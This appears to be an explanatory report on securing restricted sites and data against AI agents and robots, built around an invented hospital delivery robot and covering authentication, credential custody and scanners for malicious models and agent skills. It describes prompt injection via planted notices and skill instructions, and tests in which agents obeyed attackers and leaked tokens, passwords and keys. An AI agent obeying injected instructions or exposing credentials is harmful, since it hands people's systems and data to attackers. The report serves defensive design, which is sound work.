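# Security Scanning and Access Control for AI Systems Entering Restricted Sites and Data

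## What an access gate does and what changes when an AI system comes to it

Access control means deciding who or what may enter a place or use a body of data, and enforcing that decision. A hospital pharmacy, a naval port and a patient database are all restricted areas, because only approved parties may enter or use them. Their owners designed the controls for people with badges and programs that follow fixed code, but AI agents now seek access through the same controls. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text) chooses actions and carries them out through tools or a robot's body.

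Even the people who write the standards don't yet know how well existing access controls suit AI systems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies and agencies how AI agents differ from other software agents, what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

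### The steps of a gate

A complete gate inspects the visitor, authenticates it (checks that it is who or what it claims to be), authorizes it (decides what it may do, where, and when), enforces that decision, records it, and checks what leaves. Few gates take all six steps. At an office door, people usually aren't inspected on the way in or checked on the way out, while a secure research database may check every file that leaves.

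The *Overview of Physical Access Control Components* (2024), from the trade body the Security Industry Association (SIA), lists the parts of an electronic door as a credential, a reader, a locking device, a door position switch, a request-to-exit device and a controller. The credential is whatever a visitor presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a badge, a key or a phone. The position switch senses whether the door is open, and the request-to-exit device lets people out.

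The parts of an access gate in front of a database are mostly programs. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide to protecting an organisation's networks and data, divides them into a decision point, which determines whether to grant a request, and an enforcement point, which blocks or allows it. The enforcement point is often a proxy, a program that all traffic to the database has to pass through. At a door, the enforcement point is the lock and its controller.

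Inspection checks the visitor's condition rather than its identity. At a guarded entrance, this means a bag search or a metal detector. For a database, it means checking the machine that sends the request. Rose and colleagues list the usual checks: whether the operating system has its latest security fixes, the approved software is intact, anything unapproved is present, and the machine has known weaknesses.

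Authentication at a door starts with the card. *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, a US government guide to federal buildings, describes a reader that powers the card, reads its data and sends the data to a control panel, which looks for the holder in a stored list. More sensitive areas require more factors. A lobby needs one, such as the card. An area near a protected asset needs two, such as the card and a PIN, and the most sensitive rooms need the card, the PIN and a fingerprint or other physical feature. Software that queries a database also has to identify itself, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists such applications among the services that may need authentication before communication begins. A program has no fingerprint, and a thief could copy a PIN from its memory along with other stored data, so strong authentication of software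 tends to rest on cryptographic keys.

The main tool for authentication is the digital signature, which depends on a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature for that exact message. To authenticate a visitor, a gate can send a new random number and ask the visitor to sign it. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded reply because the gate sends a different number each time.

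Software often signs a hash of the message. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data of any length. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. Changing one character of a program changes its hash, so a gate can also use hashes to check whether a program matches the approved copy.

Authorization comes next, and determines what each party may do. A nurse's card may open the ward door at any hour but never the pharmacy, and a database rule may let a program read delivery times but not diagnoses. The holder of such permissions is called the principal, meaning the person, organisation or system that counts as acting or as having given permission. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary is still in use, ties the word to accountability and describes two ways to store permissions.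 In a list-oriented system, each protected object has a list of the principals that may use it. In a ticket-oriented system, each principal holds an unforgeable ticket for every object it may use.

Today's tokens closely resemble the tickets. A token is a short digital record, issued by a trusted service, that states what its holder may do and until when. An administrator can remove a name from a list immediately, but the gate has to be able to reach the list. A gate can often check a signed token without a network connection, but a stolen token may keep working until it expires, unless the gate can receive notice of the theft or requires further proof from the holder.

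Whatever form the permissions take, the principle of least privilege is that a system gets only those its current task needs. This limits the harm from a theft or an honest mistake.

Enforcement carries out the access decision. The door controller releases the lock, and the position switch shows whether the door has closed again, but someone can slip in behind a badge holder without being stopped by the lock or detected by the switch. At the database, the enforcement point opens the connection, monitors it and can end it. Rose and colleagues use an airport to illustrate the weakness of a single check. Once past security, passengers, staff and crew mix in the boarding area, and everyone there is considered trusted. Because a checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, they recommend moving enforcement close to each resource and keeping the zone of assumed trust as small as possible. The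 ideal behind this advice is complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object, so a successful login in the morning doesn't authorize a request for a different set of records in the afternoon.

The record should include refusals as well as entries, because a run of refusals may be the only trace of an attempted break-in. In Rose and colleagues' design, the decision component logs each approval and denial. For physical sites, the NIST control reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* requires audit logs, a check of each person's authorization before entry, and an escort for visitors where the site's rules call for one. For AI agents, Booth and colleagues raise the possibility of logging intent as well as actions, but leave open how to make such a log verifiable and tamper-proof.

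Ordinary doors lack exit checks more often than any other step, and a visitor who passes every earlier step honestly can still leave with something the owner never agreed to release. An addition to the same NIST control, reproduced as *PE-3(2)* in SPARTA, a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, calls for checks at the perimeter for information or system components leaving the site. The equivalent for data is an output check, which examines a query result, file or message before it leaves.

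### One errand of a hospital robot

An invented case will serve to keep the parts together. A nurse needs a medicine for a patient, and the hospital sends a robot under the control of an AI agent. The robot collects the medicine from the pharmacy, takes a lift, passes a locked ward door and reads the delivery record to find the right bed. On this errand it meets the following gates:

1. The hospital's entrance and network, where someone has to accept the robot and its software before it begins work at all.
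2. The pharmacy hatch, which should release this medicine to this robot.
3. The lift, which has to take a call from a machine and carry it to a restricted floor.
4. The ward door.
5. The delivery record, a database that holds patients' names as well as bed numbers.
6. The way out of the ward, where the robot may be carrying recordings, notes and messages.

Different departments, and perhaps outside contractors, run these gates, and none of them sees the whole errand. The nurse has also passed part of her permission to the robot. This is the simplest form of delegation, and the chain grows longer if the robot's agent calls on other agents.

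### What an AI agent changes

The developers of an ordinary program specify in advance which services it will call, so an administrator can read the code, or at least its documentation, and grant access to only those services. According to Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, the main difference is that an agent assembles its sequence of steps while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside observations.

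An AI agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it permission. The user states a goal, and the agent learns only after gathering some information that another resource exists or that a different tool suits the job better. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant must prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Both routes may produce an equally good report. Granting enough permission for every possible route gives the agent more than any one route needs, but if the administrator permits only the expected route, the work may stop the first time something unexpected happens.

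Least privilege thus depends on the choice of plan. The more intrusive plan may need every permission it includes, even though the task could be done without them. Zhou and Zhang write G for the permissions already granted and A(π) for those that a plan π requires. They say the agent should look, among the plans that would do the job well enough, for one with A(π) ⊆ G, which needs only permissions the agent already has. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension, propose a more modest result or seek clarification. They also suggest granting permission in stages, so that the agent first gets narrow permission to explore and then requests more once it has learned what the work involves.

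The argument is conceptual and concerns software agents, with no measurement of how often a change of plan requires access that an agent hasn't been given. It probably applies to robots too, because their surroundings also change. If the hospital's lift is out of order, the robot may find another that opens onto a corridor with a different locked door, which it has no permission to open.

People change their plans too, and a hospital porter with a broad badge meets the same broken lift. Hospitals manage this partly through measures outside the gate. The porter has had training, has signed a contract and can lose the job, and someone the hospital does not know may get an escort. An AI agent has no job to lose, and a human escort for every robot would defeat much of the purpose of having one, so control depends more on the gate.

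Another risk is prompt injection, which means placing text, images or speech where an AI agent will encounter them, so that it takes them for instructions. For the hospital robot, this could be a line in the free-text field of a delivery record, or a printed notice on a corridor wall that directs all deliveries to the loading bay. An ordinary delivery program would only store the line as data. A porter might obey the notice, but might also ring the pharmacy to check.

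Zhou and Zhang distinguish between retrieved text that informs a decision within an agent's existing permission and text that would widen that permission. In the first case, a trusted directory shows which address belongs to Alice, the approved recipient. In the second, a retrieved document contains an instruction to send a copy to Bob. To tell these apart, a system needs provenance, a record of where each piece of information entered, and a rule about which decisions each source may influence. Booth and colleagues ask which controls prevent prompt injection and, on the assumption that some injections will succeed, which ones limit the damage.

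Copying causes a problem that rarely arises at gates for people. A nurse cannot be on two wards at once, so two simultaneous entries under her name suggest a stolen or borrowed badge. Software can run in a hundred places with the same key, and its operator may have good reasons for this. Booth and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, and whether it should last or exist only for one task. An agent can also call other agents, which may run on another company's machines under other rules. The gate then receives a request from a party that the original user may never have heard of.

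A robot also brings cameras and microphones, which may capture a patient's face, a name on a whiteboard and a conversation at the bedside, whether or not the errand requires them. A human visitor sees and hears the same things but does not normally leave with an exact recording. If the robot sends video to a remote server as it drives, a check at the exit comes too late to keep that information in the ward. Prompt injection can also reach the robot through its cameras.

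A valid credential doesn't show that an AI system has good judgement or that nobody has manipulated it. When a signature passes its check, this establishes only that something with access to the private key signed the message, not why it did so. Suppose the hospital robot reads the false notice and heads for a storeroom that its badge happens to open. The badge reader accepts a genuine credential, the controller finds a genuine permission, and the log records a normal entry. A signed mission token, which ties the robot's permission to one errand, could reduce this risk if the storeroom door checks for it.

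The credential can also be broader than the permission behind it. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the content and the recipient, but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service validates this credential, so the agent can also write to Bob. Even a credential with the right limits may no longer match what is permitted, because another agent has already used up the allowance or the user has since withdrawn the permission.

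## Proving which agent or robot is asking

A gate can't apply any permission until it has identified who or what is making the request. With an AI agent or a robot, it isn't obvious what to identify. It could be a program, one running copy of the program, the language model behind it, the robot's hardware or the company that operates the robot. Proof of one identity may reveal nothing about the others.

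### A challenge and its answer

At the pharmacy hatch, the exchange of a random number for a signature could go like this:

1. Before the robot's first errand, a technician has it generate a pair of keys. The private key stays in the robot, and the hospital stores the public key next to the robot's name.
2. On arrival, the robot sends its name to the hatch.
3. The hatch replies with a new random number, the challenge.
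4. The robot signs the challenge together with the name of the gate it has contacted, and returns the signature.
5. The hatch looks up the public key under the robot's name and checks the signature. It accepts an answer only once, and only within a few seconds.

The gate's name matters in step 4 because the robot visits other gates too. If a hacked lift controller forwarded the hatch's challenge to the robot, the robot would sign the challenge together with the lift's name, and the hatch would reject the answer.

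With certificates, a large hospital doesn't have to store every robot's public key at every door. A certificate is a short document in which a trusted authority has signed a public key together with a name and an expiry date. The robot presents its certificate, the hatch checks the authority's signature, and the challenge then proceeds as before. Two programs can verify each other's identity in the same way when they open an encrypted connection, which is called mutual TLS.

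All of this depends on the enrolment in step 1. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, describes a weak form of enrolment in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data. The protocol relied on a mechanism that let any program register with a server and obtain credentials without any checks. This makes it easy to connect new agents, but it also creates many anonymous clients. Such a client can prove that it is the same one that registered earlier, but not who registered it.

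### A certificate in place of a stored password

Programs have traditionally proved their identity with a password or an API key (a long secret string) stored in a configuration file. Anyone who can read the file has the secret. Encrypting the file doesn't solve the problem, because the program then needs another secret to decrypt it, and that secret must also be protected.

Workload identity removes the stored secret. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads and issuing them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE defines a workload as a piece of software deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose. Each workload's name consists of a trust domain, usually an organisation or department whose authority signs the certificates, and a path that identifies the workload within that domain. The name of the hospital's delivery agent might be the hospital's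 domain followed by "pharmacy/delivery".

SPIRE consists of a central server and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's own word for the helper is "agent", but it contains no language model.) SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the process, which in outline is as follows:

1. An administrator registers the workload's name and the conditions that a running program must meet to receive it, such as the user account it runs under or its location on the disk.
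2. The helper starts up and proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it typically hands over an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it. A robot could use a key in a built-in security chip. If neither is available, an administrator can supply a code that expires once the helper has used it.
3. The server tells the helper which workloads may run on that machine and signs certificates for them, which the helper keeps ready.
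4. The program asks the helper for its identity over a local connection. It presents no password and doesn't even need to know its own name.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, compares that process with the registered conditions, and hands over the matching certificate.

The operating system and the cloud provider therefore supply the proof, and the hospital has to trust them instead of a password file. An attacker who controls the operating system could presumably pass off any program as the delivery agent. An account name and a file location also do not show that the code is unaltered. Showing that requires a stronger form of attestation (signed evidence of which software a machine is running).

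The certificates last one hour by default and SPIFFE's tokens last five minutes, according to *Workload Identity*, a page by the security vendor SecureW2. The software renews them automatically, so nobody has to remember to change a password.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), treats an AI agent as another workload and recommends using existing standards, including SPIFFE, rather than inventing new ones. Its six authors work for OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and four identity and security companies. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. That version is still a working document.

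### What the name refers to

A SPIFFE name refers to a program in a particular role, and a hundred copies of the program may share it. If one copy of the delivery agent obeys a false notice on a corridor wall, the name in the log doesn't show which copy it was. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier for each agent, but this rule doesn't necessarily give each copy its own. The administrator can register a different name for each robot, but then has more entries to maintain.

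The agent's name usually doesn't identify the language model. In Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, the agent is the program that sends text to a model and acts on the reply, and the model is a separate party. If a supplier replaced the model, the agent's certificate would still be valid, although the robot might respond quite differently to the same notice. The draft allows credentials to carry additional attributes, which could include the model's version. When the model runs on another company's servers, however, the hospital would probably have to rely on that company to report the version correctly.

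A key in a security chip identifies the chip, and so the robot, as long as nobody moves the chip to another machine. The certificate identifies the operator only indirectly, as the owner of the trust domain that signed it. The user is separate from both. South treats authenticating the agent's software and authenticating the person who sent it as separate problems, and reports that agents often act indistinguishably from their users. If the robot logs in to the delivery record with the nurse's account, the database authenticates the nurse and does not detect that a robot is making the request.

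### Recognising a robot by its radio

A person can't easily lend someone else a fingerprint, so it's natural to look for a similar feature in robots. *Securing the Future* (Afroze, Tu and Hei, 2024), a survey of robot security, noted that some delivery robots identified themselves to customers by a one-time password or a phone app. It called these methods insufficient and left open whether robots could have unique biometrics. *CSI-RFF* (Kong and Chen, 2026) proposes one candidate, the manufacturing flaws in a robot's WiFi card.

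Before a WiFi receiver can read a packet, it has to work out how the signal changed on the way. Each packet begins with a sequence set by the WiFi standard, and the receiver compares what arrives with that sequence. The result, called channel state information, describes the change in strength and phase at each of the narrow frequency bands that make up the signal. The packets that Kong and Chen used had 52 of these bands. Distance, walls and furniture cause most of the change, but a small part comes from imperfections in the circuitry of the sender's WiFi card and remains when the card is moved.

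The difficulty is to separate the two. For each frequency, the measured value c is

c = h(1 + f) + z

where h is the effect of the room, f is the effect of the card's flaws and z is noise. Kong and Chen convert the measurements from frequencies to delays. If the robot is in plain view of the receiver, one direct path dominates, and the room's effect is confined to a few delays close to the strongest one. The software fits an estimate of h to those delays alone and divides c by it. This leaves approximately 1 + f, from which the software builds the card's fingerprint.

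At the door, the robot sends an access request and the controller answers with a burst of short packets. The robot's card acknowledges each packet, and the controller measures the acknowledgements. Twenty acknowledgements take about a millisecond. The controller discards bad measurements, averages the rest and compares the average with the stored fingerprints of the robot the visitor claims to be. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the controller keeps the door shut.

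Kong and Chen tested this with 15 network cards, which a mobile robot carried one at a time. They recorded the reference fingerprints in an office and ran the test about 15 days later in a different room, with the robot either standing two metres from the door or approaching it at half a metre per second. Each card in turn served as the legitimate one, with the other 14 as intruders. The table gives the share of intrusions the system detected when it rejected no legitimate card.

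| Measurements per fingerprint | Robot standing still | Robot moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.26% | 61.87% |
| 5 | 91.57% | 91.14% |
| 10 | 97.82% | 97.30% |
| 20 | 99.96% | 99.57% |

Kong and Chen summarise their results more modestly, as close to 99% detection with no false alarms at 20 measurements. This is more convincing because enrolment and testing took place in different rooms, so the system can't have succeeded by memorising the room. For two cards, they also compared recordings made 14 months apart and found that the fingerprints had stayed stable.

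The conditions were favourable, though, because the robot had a clear line of sight to the receiver and the signal was about 2,500 times as strong as the noise (an average signal-to-noise ratio of 34 decibels). Kong and Chen expect worse results when something blocks the direct path, as a bed or a group of visitors might in a hospital corridor. They also used a software-defined radio, a programmable laboratory receiver, because the public tools for ordinary WiFi cards could not provide the measurements they needed.

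Cards of the same model are harder to tell apart. With up to 1% false alarms allowed, Kong and Chen's worst-case detection rate was 96.15%, and they attribute the lowest scores mainly to pairs of the same model. They tested at most five cards of any one model, but a hospital is likely to buy a fleet of identical robots.

The absence of false alarms also calls for some caution. At 20 measurements per fingerprint, the data from the second room amount to roughly 1,500 attempts by legitimate cards. Even if these were fully independent, no errors in 1,500 attempts would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 500, and a busy ward door could open 500 times within days.

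If the method were used alone, my main reservation would be that none of the intruders in the test tried to imitate another card's flaws. A determined attacker with a programmable radio might, and the test doesn't show how hard that would be. Kong and Chen offer the method as a supplement to cryptography, and it looks useful in that role because a thief who copies a robot's key onto a laptop would also have to reproduce the robot's radio. The method can't detect a hijacked program on the right robot, and a technician who replaces a broken WiFi card has to enrol the robot again.

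### Theft, replay, cloning and relay

The most direct attack on a credential is to steal it. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts both projects, acknowledges that anyone who steals a workload's key can impersonate the workload, and proposes short credential lifetimes in response. A thief who copies a one-hour certificate and its key ten minutes after issue can use them for only 50 minutes. Short lifetimes help little if the thief still controls the machine, because the helper will keep issuing new certificates to a program that meets the conditions. Kasselman and colleagues advise against giving agents permanent API keys, because these work for anyone who holds them, do not convey an identity and are hard to replace.

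In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) staged the theft of an AI agent's token for Okta, a company that sells identity products. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open source and can read files, run commands and take orders through Telegram messages. In the test, it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its owner had given it full access to a computer. An attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account.

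The attacker asked the agent to fetch a token but not to show it in the chat, because that would be a security risk. The agent agreed and displayed it in a terminal window on the owner's computer. The attacker then reset the agent, so it lost the earlier conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent took one and posted it to Telegram with the token visible. This was a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so short-lived access tokens would not have shut the attacker out. The owner would have had to revoke the refresh token, or the service would have had to require proof of a private key along with it.

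In a replay attack, the attacker records a valid message and sends it again. A fresh challenge defeats this, but a plain token involves no challenge and works for whoever presents it. SPIFFE therefore recommends certificates wherever possible. They aren't always possible, because many networks place a proxy between the two programs, and the encrypted connection in which the agent proved its identity ends there.

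For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues describe sending a proof with each request. The agent uses its private key to sign a short message that contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of its token. A recipient that keeps a list of recent numbers can refuse a second copy of the message, and a thief who has only the token can't produce a new proof. In a related method, the agent signs selected parts of the web request itself. If it signs the path but not the server's name, an attacker might be able to present the same request to a different server.

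Cloning is the corresponding problem at doors. Many older badges contain only a fixed number, which they transmit to any reader that powers them. Someone with a reader in a bag can stand next to a nurse in the lift, record the number and write it to a blank card. A robot with such a badge on its casing is an even easier target if it spends the night in a public corridor. A badge that holds a secret key in a chip and answers a challenge counters this, because the attacker can record the answers but can't extract the key from them. The door must also stop accepting the old badges, or the attacker can still clone one.

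A relay attack also gets around the challenge. One attacker stands at the pharmacy hatch with a device that imitates a badge, and another holds a device near the robot, two floors away. The devices pass the hatch's challenge to the robot's badge and the badge's answer back to the hatch. The attackers never learn the key, and every signature is genuine and fresh, but the badge producing it is not at the hatch.

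The gate can try to measure that distance by timing the answer. Radio signals travel about 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so a relay over 30 metres adds at least a fifth of a microsecond to the round trip. An ordinary badge takes far longer than this to compute its answer, and variation in that time hides the delay. Distance-bounding systems therefore use an exchange in which the badge replies almost instantly. A simpler defence for people is a PIN or a button on the badge. For a robot, the hatch could check its position using the building's own sensors rather than the robot's report. Radio fingerprinting might also help, since a relay has to retransmit the signal through its own imperfect circuitry, but Kong and Chen did not test this.

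### Keeping the key away from the model

An AI agent can also reveal its credentials when nobody is trying to steal them. In another of Kirk and Daly's tests, an OpenClaw agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The form asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent typed its entire credential store into the email field: an email address, a password, an API key and an access token for the code-hosting service GitHub. Its instructions mentioned that it had a tool for managing credentials, but nobody had told it to reveal any. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training.

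Stronger models were more careful, but not reliably so. Agents based on Claude often recognised suspicious requests, and one refused to write code that would have exposed its credentials. Yet when Kirk and Daly asked an agent for the refresh token of a test email account, it supplied the token, then immediately and correctly warned that the token was no longer safe and needed to be revoked.

Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so their tests show that such leaks happen but not how often. Their conclusion that identity providers are well placed to solve the problem also suits their employer, Okta, but the technical point doesn't depend on Okta's interest. A language model generates output from the text in its context, so once a password is there, only the model's training and any surrounding filters keep it out of the output. Kasselman and colleagues, one of whom also works for Okta, strictly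 require that the model not have access to the agent's credentials.

Meeting that requirement takes more than encrypted storage, because custody of a credential depends on whether the agent can read the secret, wherever it is stored. OpenClaw can keep secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent itself can read, and Kirk and Daly recommend a password manager such as Apple's Keychain instead. But in one of their tests, which used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the user had previously clicked "always allow" for certain Keychain items. The agent, which Kirk and Daly had told to act as a helpdesk administrator, retrieved a WiFi password and sent it to the attacker over Telegram.

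One solution is a security chip that generates the private key, signs with it and never releases it. The agent's program passes a challenge to the chip and gets back a signature, so neither the program nor the model handles the key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend such hardware where it is available but don't require it. The chip doesn't protect passwords, which a program has to send in full.

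When a system accepts only a password, a proxy can hold the password for the agent. Suppose the hospital robot needs the delivery record from such a database. The agent sends the proxy a request without the password and identifies itself with its own short-lived certificate. The proxy checks the certificate, adds the password, forwards the request to the database and returns only the record. The administrator has to fix the destination for each secret in advance. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could name an attacker's server as the database, and the proxy would send the password there.

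Neither arrangement stops a hijacked agent from misusing the credential while the agent is running on the robot. The agent can still request signatures from the chip and records from the proxy, and it will get any that their rules allow. But the attacker cannot take the key and use it elsewhere, or keep using it after the hospital has shut the robot down.

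## Scanning and attesting software before it is admitted

A robot with a genuine key may still be running harmful software. Before letting the robot onto the network, the hospital can have the software scanned for known signs of harm. It can also ask for attestation, which shows that the robot is running the version the hospital approved. The robot could still start different software after a clean scan, and the approved version could itself be harmful even if the attestation is valid. The robot's body and sensors need a separate inspection.

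### What scanners examine

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers that a program loads from a file. If the file uses Pickle, a common format for saving objects from the programming language Python, it also contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. These instructions can import a function, call it or alter an existing object, so a Pickle file can run a system command as soon as someone loads it. Newer formats such as Safetensors hold only data, but Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. It found Pickle files in 9.3% of them, including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

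An agent skill is a folder of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. The agent reads the instructions into its context and follows them with its own permissions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising tables that ends with an instruction to upload the user's file to an outside address for "validation". A skill like this can leak data without containing any harmful code. Tool descriptions, the short texts an agent uses to learn what a tool does and how to call it, carry the same risk because the model reads them too.

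Skills and programs also depend on other packages, which may be malicious. The test collection *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public hub for skills. Of these, 86.3% hid the attack behind a fake requirement to install another package first.

The simplest scanners compare a file with a list. A denylist names functions that the file must not use, and an allowlist names the only ones it may use. To check dependencies, a scanner looks up each package's name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. More elaborate tools combine several methods. According to *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner uses signatures of known threats, inspects source code and compiled code, analyses likely behaviour, and can also use a language model to assess what the skill is meant to do.

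These are all static methods, which examine the software without running it. A dynamic scanner runs the software in isolation and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, contact another computer or start another program.

### Missed and false detections in model files

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared seven tools, including their own ModelShield, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless model files.

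| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each software library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Denylist and known weaknesses | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 82 | 252 |
| DynaHug | Runs the model and looks for unusual system calls | 0 | 252 |
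| ModelShield | Runs the model and looks for harmful sequences of calls | 37 | 0 |

The lists produce false alarms because harmless models and attacks can use the same functions. Many harmless image-recognition models, for example, use a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and attackers use it too. Formats other than Pickle have the same problem. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) used Keras models to test scanners that check uploads to Hugging Face. A Keras model can include a layer with the developer's own code. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners both flagged harmless models with such a layer, and Protect AI's also missed a malicious one.

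ModelShield has to separate the model's actions from the thousands of system calls that any machine-learning software makes while loading. It tags each call with the loading or running step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. In one pattern, the program reads a file of secret keys, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as many bytes as it has just read.

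ModelShield missed 37 files. Of these, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Whether the 23 count as misses depends on what the admission check is meant to catch. A file that prints "hacked" does no damage, but the message shows that the file can run code, and a hospital would probably want to know that. ModelShield missed nine others because the test machine lacked a package the attack needed or because the attack worked only on Windows. A dynamic scanner also can't detect an attack that waits for a date or an input that never occurs during the test.

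DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, imitates the process of loading a file without carrying out the dangerous steps, and passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether the file is malicious. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because Qin and colleagues assembled the test set themselves, partly from files that had exposed the weaknesses of older scanners. The results also depend on the language model, and DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the usual one.

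Results for the same tool can differ greatly between tests. Ali and Case found that Fickling missed 82 of 84 malicious files, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could read. In both tests it flagged nearly all the harmless files, which makes it useless as an automatic gate.

Attackers can test their files against public scanners before uploading them. Ali and Case gathered 29 published variants that replace a listed function with an equivalent, pack the file in a way that scanners can't open, or misuse legitimate functions of the machine-learning software. The best of four static scanners caught 19. ModelShield caught all 29, but most of the variants carried an attack chosen to produce visible behaviour, which favours a dynamic scanner like ModelShield.

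### Missed and false detections in agent skills

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Where a scanner uses a language model, the table gives the result with the best of three models.

| Scanner | How it decides | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
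| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Rules and language model | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | AI agent | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | AI agent | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Language models help scan skills because much of the harm in a skill is in its prose, but they still confuse sensitive actions with malicious ones. The largest group of false alarms, 36% of the findings that Yang and colleagues analysed, concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. One skill that makes phone calls for the user was blocked because it sent its API key to the company that had issued the key, which is how such services normally authenticate a customer.

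In 324 of the 412 cases that AI-Infra-Guard missed across the three models, its language model had reported the threat but later dismissed it as harmless or out of scope. Better rules for reviewing findings could therefore help as much as better detection. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions along these lines and improved its overall score in eight of nine test settings.

The choice of test skills can completely change a scanner's rank. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal, Google's service that combines many antivirus programs, caught 21.6% of all 3,944 malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 from ClawHub. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of those 703, and most delivered malware that antivirus programs already recognized. VirusTotal wrongly flagged only four of 4,000 harmless skills, but the test was bound to make its false alarms look rare because all 4,000 had passed ClawHub's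 screening, which uses VirusTotal, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026).

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports 82 skills on live marketplaces that concealed an attack behind a useful function. It treats security research tools as a separate group. These tools are designed for offensive use, and whether they count as malicious depends on who installs them.

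### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms, because malicious software is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital group scans 10,000 packages, of which 100 are malicious. The scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- It flags 95 malicious packages and misses 5.
- It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless packages, which is 198.
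- It raises 95 + 198 = 293 alarms, of which 95, or about a third, are real.

In general, if a share p of the packages is malicious, the scanner catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then the share of alarms that are real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If a person needs 20 minutes to check each alarm, all 293 take about 98 hours. Staff who find that two out of three alarms are false may start approving flagged packages without looking. The scanner passed the other 9,707 packages, and nothing distinguishes the five it missed from the rest.

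The share of false alarms can be much higher in real collections. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. The scanners raised 565 alarms in total, and manual inspection confirmed eight of them, or about one in 70. Even with the invented scanner's better error rates, only about one alarm in 27 would be correct if eight of 10,000 packages were malicious.

Holzbauer and colleagues found that public skill hubs flagged between 6% and 46.8% of their skills as suspicious, depending on the hub. For 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and its source repository, they checked whether the skill's behaviour made sense as part of the wider project. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless, because an attacker can copy a respectable project and add a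 malicious skill to it.

Restricting what the hospital accepts can reduce the number of alarms more than improving the scanner can. If the hospital accepts models only in Safetensors format, the scanner doesn't have to judge whether a Pickle file's instructions are malicious. This approach doesn't work for skills, because a skill without instructions would be useless.

### Hidden triggers in the weights

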